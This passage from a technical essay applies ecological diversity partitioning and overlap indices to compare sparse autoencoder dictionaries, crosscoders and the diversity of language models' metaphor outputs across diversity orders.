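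For the Gini–Simpson index, Lande compares this division to an analysis of variance, which splits variation into parts within and between groups. The comparison is exact because the index is a sum of variances. If we pick a unit of activity at random and assign 1 to the feature it belongs to and 0 to every other feature, the number assigned to a feature with share *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*). These variances add up to 1 minus the sum of squared shares, which is the index.

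Additive beta, the part of diversity between networks, can be close to zero even when the networks share no features, so it is a poor measure of how different they are. Suppose two networks each have 100 equally active features and none in common. The Gini-Simpson index is 0.99 within each network and 0.995 in the pool, so additive beta is only 0.005. The effective number of features is 100 within each network and 200 in the pool, a ratio of 2.

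| Two networks with equally active features | Alpha (Gini–Simpson) | Gamma (Gini–Simpson) | Difference | Ratio of effective numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 each, none shared | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 2 |
| 2 each, none shared | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 5 each, 4 shared | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 1.11 |

By the additive measure, networks that share four of their five features differ four times as much as networks that share none of their 100 features. This happens because the index cannot exceed 1, so when alpha is 0.99, beta can be at most 0.01, however much the networks differ.

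The same problem affects Lande's measure of similarity, which is alpha divided by gamma. *Entropy and Diversity* applies it to two imaginary bird communities, one in Costa Rica and one in Indonesia, each with 50 equally abundant species and no species shared. The similarity is 0.5 using species richness, 0.85 using Shannon entropy and 0.99 using the Gini–Simpson index. Converting the indices to effective numbers gives 0.5 in all three cases, the lowest possible value for two equally weighted communities.

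We can keep the Gini–Simpson index if we change how its parts combine. The correct rule, according to *Entropy and Diversity*, is

gamma = alpha + beta − alpha × beta

With an alpha of 0.99 and a gamma of 0.995, this rule gives a beta of 0.5, which converts to 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 effective networks. The rule is equivalent to Whittaker's multiplication because 1 minus the index is the reciprocal of the order-2 count.

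Jost's *Partitioning diversity into independent alpha and beta components* (2007) extended the argument to every order. He uses "independent" to mean that a high or low alpha should not by itself force beta to be high or low. The journal *Ecology* ran a forum on the dispute in 2010. Baselga's *Multiplicative partition of true diversity yields independent alpha and beta components* (2010) supported Jost's position. Newman and Peres-Neto recount that others argued alpha and beta are statistically dependent under both methods. That objection concerns a different property, because two quantities can correlate across a set of forests even if every value of one is possible with every value of the other.

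Chao, Chiu and Hsieh (2012), in *Proposing a resolution to debates on diversity partitioning*, started from the forum's agreement that effective numbers are the right units. They argued that, in those units, subtracting alpha from gamma and dividing gamma by alpha are both useful but answer different questions, and that both lead to the same measures of similarity after suitable rescaling. For two networks, for example, the difference between gamma and alpha can be at most alpha, and dividing the difference by that maximum gives beta − 1, where beta is the ratio of gamma to alpha.

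Whether to use a difference or a ratio depends on the purpose. In an example from Newman and Peres-Neto, one site raises regional diversity from 10 to 20 species and another raises it from 20 to 30. Both add 10, but the first doubles the total and the second multiplies it by 1.5. An auditor who has inspected one model's features needs the difference to know how many more a second model will add, while someone comparing how much pairs of models overlap needs the ratio.

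### Networks with unequal weights

So far we have weighted the networks equally. We could instead weight them by their total activity, *w*₁ and *w*₂, as ecologists sometimes weight a site by its number of individuals. This causes problems at every order except 0 and 1.

Write *S*₁ and *S*₂ for the two networks' sums of *p*^q. If the networks share nothing, the sum for the pool is *w*₁^q*S*₁ + *w*₂^q*S*₂. Beta should then depend only on the weights, since the networks are completely distinct whatever their own diversity. Jost proves that this forces alpha to be the effective number for

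(*w*₁^q*S*₁ + *w*₂^q*S*₂) / (*w*₁^q + *w*₂^q)

At order 1, this average uses the ordinary weights. At order 0, both weights are 1, so alpha is the average number of features per network. At any other order, the weights are distorted and alpha can exceed gamma, which makes no sense if alpha is the within-network part of gamma.

Jost gives an example of two communities with three species. One has a weight of 0.995 and species shares of 0.7, 0.16 and 0.14, and the other has a weight of 0.005 and shares of 0.88, 0.09 and 0.03. At order 2, alpha is 1.868 and gamma is 1.865. He reports that alpha exceeds gamma for this pair at all orders above 1.07, and for another pair at orders between 0.01 and 0.9. For the second pair, he gives an alpha of 2.10 and a gamma of 2.08 at order ½. His abundances actually yield 2.02 and 1.97, but alpha is still larger.

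A general argument can close the small gaps that these two examples leave around orders 0 and 1. In this argument, the second network has a tiny weight *w* and uses the same features as the first.

- Above order 1, *w*^q is far smaller than *w*, so alpha stays almost exactly at the first network's count. The pooled shares move in proportion to *w*. If the second network puts nearly all its activity into the first one's dominant feature, gamma falls below alpha.
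- Between orders 0 and 1, *w*^q is far larger than *w*, so alpha gives the second network too much influence. If that network is the more diverse one, alpha rises above gamma.

For any order other than 0 and 1, a small enough *w* therefore produces a violation.

Using ordinary weights at order 2 keeps alpha below gamma, but beta then depends on how many features each network has, even when the networks share none. Suppose two such networks have weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If the heavier one has 10 equally abundant features and the lighter one has 100, beta is 1.12. If we swap the feature counts, beta is 2.09, which is more than the number of networks. With Jost's weights, beta is 1.22 in both cases.

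Chao, Chiu and Hsieh instead defined alpha as the effective number of species-community combinations divided by the number of communities. This alpha never exceeds gamma, and beta always lies between 1 and the number of communities. However, beta also depends on differences in community size. Two networks with identical feature shares but weights of 0.9 and 0.1 have a beta of 1.64 at order 2.

With equal weights, all these definitions agree, and Jost proves that alpha then never exceeds gamma at any order. Equal weights also suit networks, because an SAE's total activation depends on activation scale and the sparsity penalty, neither of which justifies letting one network dominate the pool.

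### Beta at different orders

Even when two networks are weighted equally, the diversity order can determine whether they look almost identical or almost completely different. Suppose both networks have the same 10 features, each accounting for 0.09 of a network's activity, and each network also has 100 private features accounting for 0.001 each. The shared features account for nine tenths of the activity, but most features are private.

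| | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 110 | 17.4 | 12.33 |
| Gamma | 210 | 18.7 | 12.34 |
| Beta | **1.91** | 1.07 | 1.0006 |

The two networks are close to the maximum beta diversity of 2 at order 0 but are practically identical at order 2. Pooling them halves each private feature's share of activity and doubles the number of private features. At order 1, this multiplies the effective feature count by 2 raised to the private features' total share of activity, here 2^0.1 = 1.07. At order 2, private features contribute only 0.0001 of the 0.0811 sum of squared shares used to compute alpha, so halving their contribution barely changes the count.

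Beta can also rise with the order. Two copies of the earlier network B each have 60 rare features and one dominant feature with a share of 0.4. If the copies have the same rare features but different dominant ones, beta is 1.02 at order 0, 1.32 at order 1 and 1.93 at order 2. Beta can rise even though an effective number can't, because beta is a ratio of two effective numbers.

Beta values at different orders are not directly comparable. If two networks have equally active features and each shares 30% of its features with the other, beta is 1.70 at order 0, 1.62 at order 1 and 1.54 at order 2. Beta falls as the order rises even though the overlap stays at 30%.

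Overlap indices correct for this. They run from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical shares, and for networks with equally many, equally active features they give the fraction of features in common at every order. Ecologists had devised several of them separately. *Entropy and Diversity* derives three from a single formula in alpha, gamma and the order. For two equally weighted networks, they are:

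| Order | Index | Formula | Pair with common dominant features | Pair with common rare features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sørensen | 2 − beta | 0.09 | **0.98** |
| 1 | Horn | 1 − ln(beta)/ln 2 | **0.90** | 0.60 |
| 2 | Morisita–Horn | 2/beta − 1 | **0.999** | 0.04 |

The pair that shares rare features is more similar at order 0 but less similar at orders 1 and 2. Changing the order can therefore reverse rankings of network similarity as well as rankings of feature counts. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number in the pool, is another order-0 measure and always ranks pairs the same way as the Sørensen index.

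Suppose we draw a unit of activity at random from the pooled activity of two equally weighted networks and learn which feature it belongs to. The Horn index is our average remaining uncertainty, in bits, about which network the unit came from. This uncertainty is zero if the feature occurs in only one network and one bit if it has the same share in both.

A survey of 11,696 fruit-feeding butterflies from a South American rainforest resembles the second pair. Of the 74 most common species, 47 were caught in both the canopy and the understorey, which gives a Sørensen index of 0.78. But many of the 47 live mainly in one layer and only stray into the other. The most common canopy species, *Historis acheronta*, was caught 1,882 times in the canopy and 26 times in the understorey. The Horn index calculated from the published captures is 0.33, and *Entropy and Diversity* reports a Morisita–Horn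 index of 0.18. Lande's ratio of Gini–Simpson indices is 0.95 for the same butterflies, which would suggest that the two layers are nearly identical.

Researchers also need to match the overlap index to the order of their counts. Jost requires that if three communities A, B and C are equally diverse and A is more similar to C than to B, pooling A with C gives lower diversity than pooling A with B. A similarity index meets this condition only if it depends on the shares through beta alone and falls as beta rises. Someone who counts features at order 1 but reports the fraction of latents with a match is using similarity of order 0, so the two results can contradict each other.

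### Dictionaries from different seeds

The usual measure of agreement between SAEs that differ only in random seed is the fraction of latents they share. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that in one case only about 30% of latents were shared. If every latent counts equally, this overlap gives a Sørensen index of 0.3 and a beta of 1.7. Both SAEs analyse the same network, so these values measure how much the dictionary varies between training runs.

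This variation sets a baseline for comparing networks. Suppose SAEs trained on two networks share 28% of their latents. If two SAEs trained on one of the networks with different seeds share 30%, nearly all of the apparent difference between the networks could come from the seeds. The baseline depends on the diversity order, so it needs to be calculated at the same order as the comparison.

The 30% figure is more serious the more active the unshared latents are. If each shared latent accounts for the same fraction of activity in both dictionaries, the Horn index equals the total fraction of activity from shared latents. The index is 0.3 if the unshared 70% of latents account for 70% of the activity, but 0.9 if they account for 10%.

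Suvorikova and colleagues' comparison of seeds, described in the previous section, suggests that weak latents are less reliable than strong ones. Per unit of squared activation, the weakest latents had at least nearly five times as much mismatch as the strongest. Agreement between seeds should therefore look better at higher orders, though not necessarily perfect, because the strong latents also contributed to the mismatch.

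Squared activation does not tell us whether the unshared latents fire rarely or fire weakly. To separate these explanations, we can calculate the overlap from both firings and summed activation. Suppose 30% of latents are shared and each unshared latent has a tenth of the summed activation of a shared one, because it either fires a tenth as often or fires equally often at a tenth of the strength. The overlaps are:

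| Unshared latents | Order 0 | Firings, order 1 | Firings, order 2 | Summed activation, order 1 | Summed activation, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarer | 0.30 | **0.81** | **0.98** | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Weaker | 0.30 | **0.30** | **0.30** | 0.81 | 0.98 |

If the unshared latents are rare, agreement at orders 1 and 2 is high by both measures of activity. If they are weak but not rare, agreement by firings stays at 30%. The fix depends on which is true, because more training text gives an SAE more examples of a rare feature but does not make a weak one stronger.

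All these figures depend on how latents are matched. A similarity cutoff determines whether two latents count as a match, and if only one dictionary splits a latent into near-duplicates, at least one of them is left unmatched. Splitting a dominant latent this way hardly changes the Sørensen index for large dictionaries but can lower the Morisita–Horn index considerably.

### Crosscoders

When two SAEs are trained on different models, the directions of their latents can't be compared directly because the models' activations lie in different spaces. A crosscoder avoids the matching step by fitting one dictionary to both models. It takes both models' activations on the same token, produces a single list of latent activations *z*, and reconstructs each model's activations from that list. Each latent has one direction per model. If its direction has length zero in one model, the latent is private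 to the other.

We can calculate alpha, beta and gamma directly from a crosscoder. Multiply a latent's total activation by the length of its direction in a model, and divide by the sum of these products over all latents. The result is the latent's share in that model. For example, let three latents have equal total activation:

| Latent | Length in model 1 | Length in model 2 | Share in model 1 | Share in model 2 | Pooled share |
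|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Private to model 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Private to model 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Alpha diversity is 2 at every order. Gamma diversity is 3 at order 0, 2.83 at order 1 and 2.67 at order 2, and the overlap is 0.5 at all three orders.

The sparsity penalty can make a common feature look private. The penalty for a latent is usually *λ* times its activation times the sum of its two lengths, so it acts on each model's reconstruction separately. As in an ordinary SAE, it lowers a feature's reconstructed strength by *λ*/2, or to zero if the strength is below *λ*/2. With *λ* = 0.4, a feature with a strength of 1 in the first model and 0.15 in the second is reconstructed with strengths of 0.8 and 0. The crosscoder then assigns the feature to the first model alone, although both models represent it.

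At order 0, this error causes a shared feature to be counted as private. It matters much less at order 2, because the feature had only a small share in the second model. A researcher who finds many private latents at order 0 but high overlap at order 2 should therefore check whether the penalty has removed weak features from one of the models.

A limited dictionary can bias the comparison in the opposite direction. A latent for a shared feature reduces reconstruction error in both models, while a latent for an equally strong private feature reduces it in only one. If the dictionary has too few latents to represent every feature, the training objective favors leaving out private features first, which would make the models look more alike than they are.

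### Within and between models' outputs

Researchers have already applied the division into alpha, beta and gamma to the text language models write, rather than to their internal features. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, from September 2026, examines an earlier claim that different models give much the same answers to open-ended requests. The researchers collected 50 metaphors for each of 12 topics, such as time and love, from each of 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A separate model converted every response into a vector. They then calculated the effective rank (order 1, from covariance eigenvalues) and the participation ratio (order 2) within each model, between the models' average vectors, and across all 750 responses on a topic.

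They repeated this with five other prompts. The one that described the model as a poet known for startling imagery raised the pooled effective rank the most.

| Effective rank, average over topics | Plain request | Poet prompt | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within models | 17.4 | 28.9 | 66% |
| Between model averages | 6.5 | 8.1 | 26% |
| Pooled | 43.7 | 120.2 | 175% |

The pooled participation ratio rose from 13.8 to 44.8, so both orders agree that the poet prompt spreads the responses over more directions.

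The between-model figures count the directions in which the 15 models' averages differ. They are not beta in Whittaker's sense, because multiplying them by the within-model figures does not give the pooled figures. Dividing the pooled ranks by the within-model ranks gives about 2.5 for the plain request and 4.2 for the poet prompt. However, this ratio reflects differences in sample size as well as differences between models, because the pool contains 750 responses and each model only 50.

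We can estimate this effect at order 2 with the earlier formula for the participation ratio's bias. If all 15 models drew their responses from the same distribution, a pooled ratio of 13.8 would correspond to about 11 in a sample of 50, and a pooled ratio of 44.8 to about 24. Beta would appear to be 1.26 for the plain request and 1.84 for the poet prompt, although its true value would be 1 for both. Comparing each model's 50 responses with 50 drawn from the whole pool would remove most of this bias.

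Time's rank among the study's 12 topics depends heavily on the measure, though not on the order. Time is the least diverse topic by the average dissimilarity of responses within a model, but the second most diverse by effective rank and the most diverse by participation ratio. Most responses about time cluster tightly, but their small differences point in many directions. Effective rank and participation ratio use each direction's share of the variance and not the total, so neither reflects how tight the cluster is.

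The researchers also had a language model label what each response compares time to. A river appears in 80.5% of the 750 responses. The individual comparisons fall into 37 kinds, and the published order-1 count is 6.23. That count treats the 23 rarest kinds as one category. Separating them raises it to about 7.1 but leaves the order-2 count at about 3.6.

Among the 617 responses that commit to one metaphor, 85.1% use the river. The order-1 count is 1.86, which on its own could suggest two equally common metaphors, and the earlier claim described two clusters, rivers and weavers. Two equally common metaphors would have a count of 2 at both orders, but the river's share limits the order-2 count to about 1.4. Reporting both counts therefore distinguishes one dominant metaphor with a tail of rare ones from two equal clusters.

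More directions do not necessarily mean more ideas. Under the poet prompt, the pooled effective rank nearly tripled, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a change the researchers could not distinguish from chance. These measurements also do not show how many features the models share. Two models with different features could both write that time is a river, and models could also write different metaphors because they use the same features differently.
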